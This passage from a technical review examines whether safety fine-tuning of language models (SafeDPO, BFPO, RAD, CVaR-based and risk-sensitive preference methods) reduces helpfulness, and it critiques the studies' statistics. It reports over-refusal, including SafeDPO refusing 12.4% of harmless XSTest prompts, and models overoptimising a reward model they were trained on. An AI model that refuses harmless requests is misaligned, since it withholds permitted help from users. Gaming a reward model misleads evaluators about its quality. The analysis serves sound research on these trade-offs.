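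In a second experiment, the researchers added a short safety stage to Zephyr's training, so the original Zephyr is a reasonable baseline. They found about 1,500 prompts to which Zephyr gave harmful responses, then used a classifier to label those responses for safety and another model to rank them for helpfulness. Training on this data with BFPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 11.0 to 14.4 and the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%.

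The rise of 3.4 points is about two standard errors. Part of it may come from the helpfulness rankings in the added data rather than from the safety labels. DPO, IPO and a reinforcement-learning method all scored 13.07 after training on the same prompts, which is odd for three different methods. A control trained on the helpfulness rankings without the safety labels would show how much of the gain came from the extra preference training.

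### Opposite answers from the same models

The SafeDPO experiments have a better control. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and trained separate copies with different methods, including DPO on helpfulness labels alone. They tested the models on about 800 prompts from the same dataset, many of them requests for something harmful.

They measured helpfulness in two ways. A trained reward model gave scores on a scale where the SFT model is at 0 and the helpfulness-only model is at 10, and GPT-4 scored each response out of 10. They used a cost model to count the harmless responses. The last column of the table shows the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refused wholly or partly. These prompts resemble harmful ones and come from XSTest, a separate benchmark.

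| Model | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Harmless responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 4.25 | 45.5% | not reported |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 10 | 4.32 | 37.6% | 0% |
| DPO, pairs with a safe winner | 9.08 | 5.43 | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 0.52 | 6.69 | 75.7% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 7.68 | 89.0% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 8.14 | 96.9% | 12.4% |

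SafeDPO lost more than half of the helpfulness that ordinary preference training had added, as measured by the reward model. It scored 3.1 points below the helpfulness-only model on the reward model's original scale. If that gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would give SafeDPO a 4% chance of beating the helpfulness-only model. GPT-4, however, rated SafeDPO almost twice as helpful as that model.

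The study also reports win-rates against the SFT model, so the tax can be calculated directly. With GPT-4 judging helpfulness and ties counted as half, the helpfulness-only model had a win-rate of 57% and SafeDPO had 89%, a tax of −31 points. With two other sets of judging instructions, taken from earlier safety studies, the tax was −25 and −28 points. When GPT-5.1 compared the two trained models directly, it chose SafeDPO's answer as more helpful 84.5% of the time.

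Kim and colleagues suspected that the GPT judges were marking down unsafe answers when they were supposed to assess only helpfulness. They therefore repeated the GPT-5.1 comparison on pairs in which both answers were safe, and SafeDPO's share of wins fell to 62%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 285 such pairs, enough to put the result clearly above 50%. But this filter removes every prompt on which the helpfulness-only model gave an unsafe answer, and those are the prompts where safety training is most likely to lower the win-rate. The result suggests that the SafeDPO model writes good safe answers, but it is weak evidence of how a judge would weigh a refusal against a useful but harmful reply.

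Human annotators disagreed with GPT-4. Five people assessed two responses per model to each of 100 questions, and were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. They rated 87% of the SFT model's responses as helpful, against 50% for both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They rated 43% of the SFT model's responses as safe, against 94% for SafeDPO and 93% for Safe RLHF. These figures have no confidence intervals, but the 37-point drop in helpfulness is several times larger than the sampling error from 100 questions.

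The human test left out the helpfulness-only model, so the 37-point drop is measured from the starting model and is probably a minimum for the helpfulness lost by training against harmful outputs. The figure is a difference in the share of responses rated helpful, and a win-rate could fall by a different amount. It also depends heavily on the questions, because under these instructions a model was bound to lose points for declining a harmful request.

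The choice of reward model matters nearly as much as the choice between human judges and GPT-4. The table uses a reward model that had no role in training the models. Kim and colleagues also tried an older reward model, very similar to the one used in Safe RLHF training. It gave Safe RLHF a score of 10, the helpfulness-only model 4.9 and SafeDPO 1.3. Those scores alone would suggest that Safe RLHF lost no helpfulness. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to overoptimisation, because Safe RLHF had been trained to score highly on an almost identical reward model.

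This is one of the few studies here that trained the same method more than once. Over three random seeds, SafeDPO's helpfulness score averaged 4.4 (standard error 0.1) and Safe RLHF's averaged 3.2 (standard error 0.5). Variation between training runs could therefore easily explain the small difference between them in the main table, 4.61 against 4.23, but not the gap of more than five points between either method and the helpfulness-only model.

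XSTest is the only part of the study that isolates harmless requests. SafeDPO refused 12.4% of them, about four times as many as Safe RLHF. If each refusal lowered the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, as in the earlier example, SafeDPO's win-rate on these prompts would fall by about 5 points. Ordinary prompts look less like harmful ones than these do, so the loss in everyday use should be smaller.

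### Whether better optimisation can avoid the trade-off

Some of the tax could come from how training combines its two goals. If helpfulness and harmlessness have fixed weights, each update follows a weighted sum of the directions that improve each one. When these directions conflict, the update can make the model worse at one of the goals.

In a hypothetical model with two adjustable numbers, helpfulness improves in the direction (1, 0) and harmlessness in the direction (−0.5, 1). With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the weighted sum is (0.7, 0.2), and a small step in that direction makes harmlessness slightly worse. Conflict-averse gradient descent, an existing method, searches near the weighted sum for a direction that is better for whichever goal gains least. Here it could produce (0.57, 0.46), which improves both goals.

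Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, found that this correction can favor the goal with the smaller weight too much. Their method, RACO, caps each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer chose. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs of responses. They compared the RACO models head-to-head with models trained with a plain weighted sum or with AMoPO, another method for several objectives.

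GPT-5.1 judged the answers, with instructions to consider both helpfulness and harmlessness but put harmlessness first. RACO's win-rates ranged from 47% to 71% with equal weights on the two goals, and from 53% to 77% with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. When harmlessness had the larger weight, RACO lost some comparisons, with a win-rate as low as 43%. The percentages were published without confidence intervals. They are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, and with that many prompts, a win-rate between about 40% and 60% is hard to distinguish from an even result.

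None of the opponents was trained only for helpfulness, so these win-rates cannot show whether harmlessness training lowers win-rate. Separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores are more informative. Chen and colleagues report that when harmlessness was weighted heavily, models trained with the competing methods became more harmless but lost considerable helpfulness. Models trained with RACO stayed substantially more helpful and ended slightly less harmless. The size of the helpfulness loss therefore depended on the training method, even with the same data and weights.

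Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a more persistent trade-off between helpfulness and safety in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Agents can cause harm by acting carelessly on a legitimate request. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug without specifying the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order, scoring 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

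The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 language models and built DPO pairs from those attempts. He then trained each of the four models for safety, for helpfulness, for both in sequence (in each order), or for both at once. Each run trained on 72 tasks and tested on the other 72, with three random splits. Two language models served as evaluators, and each scored only the models trained on the other's ratings.

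Across all these configurations, models that gained more safety over their starting point tended to lose more helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once gave another point on the same line. The outcome is a task score rather than a direct comparison of two agents' answers, so it does not translate into a win-rate.

An agent can earn full marks for both helpfulness and safety by looking up the missing information and then acting safely, so the scoring rules don't make this result inevitable. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the helpfulness evaluator's instructions, and the two scores were almost unrelated across the attempts in the training data (R² = 0.01). GPT-5 mini did well on both, averaging about 2.5 on helpfulness and 2.4 on safety according to one evaluator.

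Plaut suggests that DPO may be unable to find the better strategies, that the training data may have been too small, or that safety and helpfulness may interact in some more fundamental way. A lack of data is plausible for the models trained on both goals, because far fewer pairs differed enough in their combined score to be usable. He also trained only a small set of added weights, although a larger set gave roughly the same results.

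The design of the experiment probably also contributes to the neat line. Several configurations deliberately push towards one goal or the other, which spreads the models along a single trade-off. One evaluator scored the four models between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness and between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety at the start, so they had much more room to gain safety than helpfulness. Training for helpfulness after safety undid only 16% of the safety gain on average, and Plaut could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. If it was, the line would show the effect of combining safety training that works with helpfulness training that doesn't.

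### Which designs find a tax

| Result | Comparison | Measure of helpfulness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | SafeDPO against helpfulness-only DPO | Independent reward model | From 10 to 4.6 |
| Tax | SafeDPO against SFT | People told to ignore safety | From 87% to 50% rated helpful |
| Tax | Agents with more and less safety training | Task score | Falls as safety rises |
| No tax | BFPO against Zephyr | AlpacaEval 2.0 | From 11.0 to 13.3, within noise |
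| Gain | Zephyr with and without a BFPO stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 | From 11.0 to 14.4, borderline |
| Gain | SafeDPO against helpfulness-only DPO | GPT-4, win-rate against SFT | From 57% to 89% |
| Gain | HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | GPT-4o mini, direct comparison | 62.5% win-rate |

RACO is missing from the table because its win-rates have no suitable baseline. HC-RLHF's gain is also only a gain over another safety-trained model.

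Whether safety training raises or lowers win-rate varies more with the judge than with the training method. SafeDPO shows both a loss and a gain relative to the same helpfulness-only model on the same prompts. The clear losses come from measures that gave little or no extra credit for safety. The largest gain comes from a GPT judge on prompts that often ask for something harmful, where such a judge tends to score a refusal above a harmful answer.

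The results also depend on the prompts and the training data. BFPO's results come from general instructions, most of which a safety-trained model has no reason to refuse, and half of its training pairs taught helpfulness on ordinary tasks. SafeDPO was trained and mainly tested on a dataset about harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained on safety pairs alone, the AlpacaEval score fell to 4.3, so the helpfulness data probably prevents much of the loss on ordinary requests.

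A stricter safety rule had no consistent effect on helpfulness scores. HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF despite having a tighter limit. SafeDPO, which is designed to rule out unsafe answers completely, scored about the same as Safe RLHF with both the independent reward model and the human annotators. However, SafeDPO refused more harmless prompts that look dangerous, 31 of 250 compared with 8 for Safe RLHF.

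## Experiments that target the worst outputs

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still produce its worst outputs, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Most safety training is vulnerable to this problem. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Safe RLHF and most existing methods as typically risk-neutral.

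A cost model's scores have no floor, so a limit on the average score can reward a model for replacing a safe answer with a more guarded one. An objective based only on the worst outputs doesn't reward that change, so it might remove severe outputs with less damage to the helpfulness of ordinary answers. It could also do more damage if heavy pressure to avoid rare disasters makes the model guarded with every request that resembles a dangerous one.

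### Training on the lowest scores

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, gradually removed the best-scoring outputs from training. They used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a single reward instead of separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The model trains on full batches for a set number of updates. The algorithm then starts to discard the best-scoring outputs, shrinking the batch at a constant rate until only a target share is left. With batches of 100 and a target of 40%, for instance, the model might learn from all 100 outputs at first, then from the worst 95, the worst 90 and so on down to the worst 40.

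The slow start is necessary because the standard update for conditional value at risk (CVaR) weights each remaining output by its score minus the cut-off score, a difference that is never above zero. The update can therefore push the model away from bad outputs, but the model learns nothing from good ones. Chaudhary and colleagues wanted the model to train on successful outputs before the filter removed them. They also started from an SFT model trained only on positive or non-toxic text.

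The researchers used GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older language models. In one task, the model had to complete a film review positively, whatever the tone of its opening. In two others, it had to continue passages of varying toxicity in a non-toxic way. The researchers scored the continuations with a sentiment or toxicity classifier instead of measuring a preference win-rate.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse models scored better on average over all prompts than ordinary RLHF models, and did particularly well on the most negative or toxic prompts. Ordinary RLHF optimizes the average score, so if fully optimized, it should have done at least as well overall. The ordinary runs probably stopped short of that optimum, or the filtering helped training in some other way.

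One of their examples shows that a classifier's score can differ greatly from a person's preference. The prompt is a review that ends "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", stays positive, and scores +0.69. The ordinary RLHF model writes a more mixed continuation and scores −1.50. The classifier measures positive sentiment, as the task required, but someone who wanted help finishing that review would be unlikely to choose an ending that contradicts its opening. A higher score on the worst prompts could therefore accompany a lower preference win-rate on those prompts.

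### Comparing two distributions of harm

Chittepu and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF and changed only the constraint. Their method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the trained model's costs with those of the reference policy quantile by quantile. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so the 90th percentile of cost separates the most harmful tenth of responses from the rest. Statisticians call it first-order stochastic dominance when one model's cost is no higher than the other's at every quantile.

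Full dominance is hard to optimise, so RAD adds up the improvements instead. Training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to

average over quantiles of [weight × max(0, reference cost − model's cost)] ≥ κ

where κ is the total improvement that the developer demands. The following invented example has four quantiles and a κ of 10.

| Cost | Safest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Worst quarter | Average |
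|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −15 | −5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Model A | −45 | −25 | 5 | 25 | −10 |
| Model B | −20 | −15 | −10 | 0 | −11.25 |

With equal weights, model A's total improvement is (30 + 20 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 12.5. It satisfies the constraint even though its worst quarter is more harmful than the reference policy's, because the formula counts quantiles that got worse as zero. Model B improves in every quarter, so its total of 11.25 equals the fall in its average cost. Equal weights therefore act much like another limit on the average, and only unequal weights can add special protection against severe outputs. If all the weight is on the worst quarter, model A's total is 0 and model B's is 15, so only model B satisfies the constraint.

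Chittepu and colleagues prove that meeting the constraint lowers the weighted cost by at least κ if no quantile with nonzero weight has worsened. They report that any such worsening typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

The algorithm applies the constraint by adding bonuses to the rewards of individual responses. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and the algorithm pools the costs across the batch to estimate the quantiles. A response earns a bonus for every quantile whose cost is at least as high as its own. The bonus depends on the quantile's weight, on how much the total would grow if that quantile improved, and on a multiplier λ that rises while the total is below κ. Because the total changes abruptly where a gap changes sign, the researchers replace it with a smoothed version based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another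 as efficiently as possible.

CVaR weights attach a bonus only to the quantiles in the worst tenth. Every response below the 90th percentile of cost receives the full bonus, so the constraint doesn't reward the model for making a safe answer even safer. This implements the idea that a tail objective might leave ordinary answers unaffected.

### RAD's effect on reward win-rate

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on the Alpaca example answers. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues trained seven variants of RAD with different weights, three times each. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF an average limit of −10 because the SFT model's average cost was close to zero.

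On the BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model classified 55% of the SFT model's responses as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's. The table gives the results for RAD, with the standard deviation across the three training runs. The second column, calculated from the published formulas and settings, shows how strongly each variant concentrates on severe outputs.

| RAD weights | Share of weight on the worst tenth | Safe responses | Reward win-rate against Safe RLHF |
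|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 92% ± 5 | about level |
| Wang | 14% | 96% ± 0 | about level |
| Linear | 19% | 94% ± 3 | lower |
| Power | 27% | 96% ± 1 | about level |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% ± 1 | about level |
| Value at risk (VaR) | about 40% | 88% ± 10 | lower |
| CVaR | 100% | 97% ± 0 | lower |

VaR is the cost at a single quantile, here the 90th percentile, and the researchers smoothed it over neighbouring quantiles. The Wang, linear, power and exponential weights rise gradually from the safest responses to the most harmful.

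The CVaR variant reduced unsafe responses from about 7% to about 3%. Two of the seven variants, uniform and VaR, had lower averages than Safe RLHF and varied a lot between runs. Chittepu and colleagues' claim that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses than the baselines overstates the results for these two.

The reward win-rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores one model's response above the other's. The two variants that put the most weight on the worst tenth of outputs had lower reward win-rates than Safe RLHF, which suggests that concentrating on severe outputs lowers the win-rate. The linear variant does not fit this pattern, because it also did worse than Safe RLHF, while the power and exponential variants, which put more weight on the worst outputs than it did, matched Safe RLHF.

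The effects on harm help distinguish a real trade-off from poor training. Relative to Safe RLHF, the CVaR variant lowered the cost of the worst tenth of outputs by 56.6 on an arbitrary scale (standard deviation 10.4 across runs). Its average cost was slightly higher, by 12.5 (standard deviation 2.8), as one would expect from a constraint that ignores the safer nine-tenths. The linear variant did not improve even its own weighted cost, which was 0.5 worse (standard deviation 11.6), and the VaR variant did not improve its own measure either. These two variants lost reward win-rate without any measurable gain in protection, so their losses look more like the result of poor training than of a trade-off with safety.

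CVaR is therefore the only variant in which a lower reward win-rate came with a clear gain in the tail. The exponential and Wang variants also lowered their weighted costs, by 22.2 and 27.9 (on different scales), without a visible loss of reward win-rate. Both reductions are uncertain, because they come from only three runs, with standard deviations of 10.0 and 15.0. Still, they suggest that a developer can put extra weight on severe outputs without ignoring all the others, and that doing so may lower the reward win-rate less than CVaR does.

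Safe RLHF is an imperfect control for these comparisons because its runs trained an additional network to estimate future rewards, whereas RAD used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the same lightweight algorithm as HC-RLHF. The uniform variant is a better control for the CVaR variant because it shares RAD's algorithm and comes close to an average limit. The two variants' results against Safe RLHF suggest that CVaR weights lower the reward win-rate compared with uniform weights, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

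The choice of scorer is a more serious weakness. The reward model that scored helpfulness had also guided the training of RAD and Safe RLHF. In the SafeDPO experiments, an overlap of this kind changed which method appeared more helpful. People might therefore find a RAD model more or less helpful than Safe RLHF even when the two score equally on the training reward. The cost model that classified responses as safe had also guided training, so the percentages of safe responses may be inflated for the same reason.

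Chittepu and colleagues also divide each model's responses by whether they won or lost on reward. Safe RLHF's responses were safe 96% of the time when they beat the SFT model's and 61% of the time when they lost. Overall, 93% of its responses were safe, which implies that Safe RLHF won about nine in ten comparisons. For every RAD variant, too, the responses that beat the SFT model's were safe more often than those that lost.

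The losing responses were generally less safe than the winning ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety training lowered the reward mainly by turning useful answers into refusals. The reward model may score safe responses somewhat higher. Training may also have failed to change the model's behaviour on some prompts, so its answers there stayed unsafe and had no advantage in reward. Only the CVaR variant's losing responses were safer than its winning ones. Against Safe RLHF, 98% of its losing responses were safe, compared with 96% of its winning ones. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the model sometimes losing because it is too careful.

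### Harmful requests from outside the training data

Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content that was not used to train the models or their scorers. All seven RAD variants beat the SFT model, winning 67% to 77% of comparisons outright, while Safe RLHF won 68%.

The comparisons with Safe RLHF were much closer. The last column below counts a tie as half a win.

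| RAD weights | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful | Safety win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% | 49% |
| Wang | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% | 50% |
| Linear | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% | 53% |
| Power | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% | 55% |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% | 54% |
| VaR | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 54% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% | 52% |

Five of the seven variants beat Safe RLHF, all but the uniform and Wang variants. Chittepu and colleagues take these results as evidence that weighting the tail makes a model more robust to unfamiliar requests. However, the advantages are small, and several of the percentages have standard deviations of around ten points across runs. Only the power variant has a gap between wins and losses that clearly exceeds that variation.

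The ranking also differs from the cost model's. CVaR had the highest share of safe responses on BeaverTails but only the fifth-highest safety win-rate on HarmBench, while VaR had the lowest share on BeaverTails and was among the best on HarmBench. Some of this is noise, and some may come from models learning the cost model's quirks. The four-point gain in safe responses is therefore a less reliable measure of CVaR's benefit than it looks.

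HarmBench cannot detect a loss of helpfulness. Its requests are harmful and the judge assessed only which response was less harmful, so a model that refused everything would do very well.

### A model with adjustable caution

The right amount of caution depends on the use. Developers of a medical service may want to avoid almost any severe error, while too much caution would make a creative writing tool less helpful. Some researchers have therefore tried to give developers finer control. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) let developers specify the improvement they want at particular quantiles of one or more rewards. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose caution users can change without retraining.

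The control in their method is the CVaR level α, the share of worst outcomes that counts. At α = 0.1 the model should protect the worst tenth of its responses, and at α = 0.9 it should behave much like a model trained on the average. Smaller values therefore mean more caution. (RAD labels the worst tenth 0.9, following the opposite convention.)

During training, the algorithm draws a random α for each prompt and the model writes several responses. Chaudhary and colleagues found the tail by sorting scores and keeping the lowest. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict where the tail begins, using a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced:

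CVaR at α = the maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(0, η − outcome)]

Here η is a trial threshold. The policy from the earlier example wins 85% of comparisons on eight prompts and 10% on the other two. At α = 0.2, a threshold of 50% gives 50 − 5 × (0.2 × 40) = 10%, which is the correct average for the worst two prompts. An excessively high threshold of 90% gives 90 − 5 × (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5) = −10%. Maximising over η therefore identifies the worst prompts without sorting them, and training can improve the threshold and the model together.

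The two methods also differ in which outcomes they compare. Chaudhary and colleagues filter a pooled batch of many prompts, so the later stages of training concentrate on the prompts with the worst results. An ordinary prompt can drop out of the batch altogether, leaving only the KL penalty to preserve the model's answers to it. Liu and colleagues define the tail separately for each prompt, as the worst responses the model might give to it, and then average over prompts, so an ordinary prompt keeps its full influence. Pooling might therefore be riskier for preference win-rate on everyday requests, though neither study tests this directly.

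To make the model adjust to α, Liu and colleagues added five sets of adjustments to some of its weights and a small network that mixes them according to α. This added about 1% to the number of parameters in Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter model used in their main experiments. They trained at five levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at four levels in between. On prompts from a safety dataset, the adjustable model scored within 0.04 points of separate models trained for each test level, while the untrained model scored more than 11 points lower. Describing the risk level in the untrained model's prompt worked far less well.

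These scores measure harmlessness. The study also reports win-rates on the safety prompts, where the separately trained models beat the adjustable one between 52.5% and 56.4% of the time. However, the judge rated how safe each response was, so these win-rates cannot show whether the training lowered performance. The training objective for this task was to reduce the cost, with no reward for a useful answer, so only the KL penalty discouraged empty or evasive responses.

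Liu and colleagues trained the comparison models with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each at a fixed level of risk. Comparing these models is the closest thing to a test of how much caution reduces performance. The table shows the most cautious and the least cautious. Higher scores are better on every task.

| Task and share of outcomes averaged | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% |
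|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Harmlessness, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive sentiment, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive sentiment, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Absence of toxicity, worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Absence of toxicity, worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

The cautious models did much better on the worst fifth of outcomes. On the worst four-fifths, which is close to an ordinary average, they were clearly better on harmlessness and about equal on toxicity. They may have done worse only on the film reviews, where positive sentiment fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Both scores have standard deviations of about 0.25 over five runs, so chance could easily explain the difference.

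The harmlessness result is surprising, because a model trained on the worst 90% should have an advantage when the test averages the worst 80%. Liu and colleagues suggest that keeping only the lowest scores optimises CVaR less effectively than their method, which did better in most cases when they trained models with it at the same fixed levels. If so, part of the apparent benefit of caution in these experiments may come from differences in how well each run trained.

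An adjustable model would allow a cleaner test of the performance tax than a pair of separately trained models. Changing α leaves the training data, random seed and stored weights the same, so a judge could compare the helpfulness of the cautious and permissive settings on ordinary prompts. The test would also check the design's assumption that people prefer the permissive setting for casual conversation. Liu and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

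## A cross-play test across opponents and harm categories

The tail-sensitive methods in the previous section were evaluated with scores for harm, sentiment or reward, which don't show whether a judge comparing two answers would like the resulting models less. Horwitz and colleagues measured preference win-rate directly, against eight opponents and on four sets of prompts, and reported "no statistically significant drop". Their results are compatible with that conclusion but don't rule out a drop of a few points. The gains in their tables come from a comparison that changes two things at once.

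### How sampled opponents enter the loss

Horwitz and colleagues call their method risk-sensitive preference games. It keeps the two-player game from the section on theory but changes how training scores a response. For each prompt:

1. Training takes two candidate responses, A and B.
2. The current model writes several more responses to the same prompt, which serve as opponents.
3. The judge gives the probability that A beats each opponent response, and does the same for B.
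4. A risk measure reduces each set of probabilities to a single score.
5. The weights move so that the model favours A over B, relative to the reference policy, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two scores.

The loss in step 5 is a squared error:

(shift in the log-odds of A against B − (score of A − score of B) / β)²

The shift is the log-odds of A against B under the model, minus the log-odds under the reference policy. This is the IPO loss, where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. Risk-neutral training takes the plain average in step 4.

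In an invented example, responses A and B face the same eight opponent responses. A has an 80% chance of beating six of them and a 20% chance of beating the other two, while B has a 60% chance against each. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and β is 0.1.

| Score in step 4 | A | B | How often the trained model picks A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65% | 60% | 62% |
| Entropic risk, parameter 10 | 34% | 60% | 7% |
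| CVaR at 0.25 | 20% | 60% | 2% |

Against these opponents, the risk-neutral model wins about 63% of the time and the two tail-sensitive models about 60%. This three-point drop follows directly from the objective, because nothing in the loss keeps average performance from falling.

Reversing the sign of the risk measure would make the same formula reward a response for its best results, which Horwitz and colleagues warn would produce optimism instead of robustness.

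The framework can apply risk to four things: prompts, candidate responses, groups such as annotators or levels of severity, and opponents. Applying risk to groups or opponents changes the target equilibrium, while applying it to prompts or candidate responses changes only the path training takes towards the same target for each prompt. Most of the theory and experiments concern risk over opponents.

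### What the theorems guarantee

Horwitz and colleagues prove results about convergence, uniqueness and sample size. None of the theorems concerns the average win-rate.

In the ordinary game the two payoffs add up to a constant, so developers can train a single model against itself. A risk measure generally breaks that property, and each player might then need a separate model, which would make training more expensive. Horwitz and colleagues show that enough of the property remains for self-play to work, provided that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk score.

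They also prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium and that training approaches it at a steady rate, as long as the risk measure does not distort the game too strongly for the chosen β. If the distortion is stronger, training can cycle instead of converging.

A model that samples only a few opponent responses will misjudge the risk. The error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and longer training does not remove it. The researchers therefore designed a procedure that tracks this bias and subtracts it. In a small numerical game with 15 samples per step, the procedure reduced the remaining squared error about fiftyfold.

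Finally, the distance between the true equilibrium and one estimated from *n* stored comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For entropic risk, however, the bound on this distance contains a factor of e^(4λ), where λ is the risk parameter. The best model in the experiments used a parameter of 10. If this is λ, the factor is e^40, or more than 10^17, and the bound is too loose to be useful for a dataset of any realistic size.

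All of this concerns reaching the risk-sensitive equilibrium and does not establish how often the policy found there wins on average. The win-rate bound in the theory section implies that this policy cannot beat the risk-neutral equilibrium without drifting further from the reference policy. "Robustness without a performance tax" is therefore a claim about experimental results.

### Models, opponents and prompts

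The main evaluation covers eight models.

| Model | Training after SFT |
|---|---|
| SFT | None |
| EGPO | Earlier risk-neutral method |
| Risk-neutral mirror descent | Average over eight opponent responses |
| Risk-neutral extragradient | Average over eight opponent responses |
| Entropic | Entropic risk over eight opponent responses, parameter 10 |
| CVaR | Average over the worst quarter of the eight |
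| Group-weighted | Fixed extra weight on severe harms |
| Group-weighted with CVaR | CVaR across levels of severity |

Mirror descent and extragradient are two ways of updating the weights. Mirror descent takes one step in the direction that currently looks best. Extragradient first takes a trial step, checks which direction looks best from there, and then takes the real step in that direction from the original position. This helps prevent cycling. The entropic and CVaR models in this list use mirror descent.

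The group-weighted model comes closest to what people usually mean by training hard against severe harm. Its training loss weights the safe, mild, moderate and severe groups 1:2:4:8, so the severe group counts for 53% of the loss however rare it is in the data.

In the cross-play evaluation, every model under test faces all eight opponents. Five are the SFT model at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0.1 the model nearly always picks the most probable word, while at 3.0 its text is close to random. The other three are chat models from outside the experiment, Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and SmolLM2. Each model under test writes four responses to each prompt.

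The prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF and played no part in training. They form four strata:

- 100 random prompts.
- 100 conflict prompts, where the dataset's preference label and safety label disagree.
- 100 prompts with the most severe safety violations.
- 136 prompts with the mildest violations.

The appendix compares tail-sensitive models with their risk-neutral counterparts only indirectly, through results against other models, because none of the eight opponents is a risk-neutral model from the same experiment. A head-to-head contest between the two would be the most direct measure of any drop in win-rate.

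### Average win-rates

On the random stratum, Horwitz and colleagues report that the entropic and CVaR models did at least as well as the risk-neutral mirror-descent model against every opponent, on preference, safety and combined win-rate. The safety gains were 1 to 3 percentage points. The entropic model's combined win-rate was 82.2% against the SFT model at its normal temperature and 99.2% against it at another temperature.

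The main evidence on preference is a set of curves showing how many prompts fall below each win-rate. The curves for the models trained on eight opponent samples lie close together on all four strata, which reasonably suggests that there was no large loss in win-rate. If a tail-sensitive model had done much worse on some class of prompts, or had given more refusals that the judge rated poorly, its curve would have shifted visibly to the left.

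A small drop in preference win-rate is harder to rule out. Curves that look alike on a graph can differ by two or three points on average, and with only 100 prompts, a real drop of that size could fail to reach statistical significance. The experimental section and its appendix give standard deviations and bootstrap intervals but describe no test of the difference in win-rate.

The paper's descriptions of the averages are not entirely consistent either. In the main text, the entropic and CVaR models are level with or ahead of the others, and the group-weighted models are a few points behind against every opponent. In the appendix's discussion of the same stratum, the eight-sample risk-neutral models and the group-weighted model have the highest average safety and combined win-rates. Both statements could be true if the first compares models opponent by opponent and the second is loosely worded,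 but gains of 1 to 3 points are small enough for the ordering to depend on such details.

During training, the tail-sensitive mirror-descent models also drifted slightly further from the SFT reference model than the risk-neutral ones did. Under the win-rate bound, a model that drifts further can reach a higher win-rate. A fair test would therefore compare models at equal drift, for example by stopping the tail-sensitive run earlier or giving it a slightly larger β. Otherwise, a small gain from the extra drift could cancel out a small loss in win-rate from tail-sensitive training.

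The judge also supplied the preferences during training, so these win-rates measure how well each model learned to please that judge.

### The worst prompts

All three results tables in the paper report combined win-rates on the prompts where each model did worst. The table below shows the change in combined win-rate on the worst quarter of prompts, in percentage points, relative to a risk-neutral model trained with mirror descent.

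| Tail-sensitive training | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, parameter 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Entropic, parameter 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
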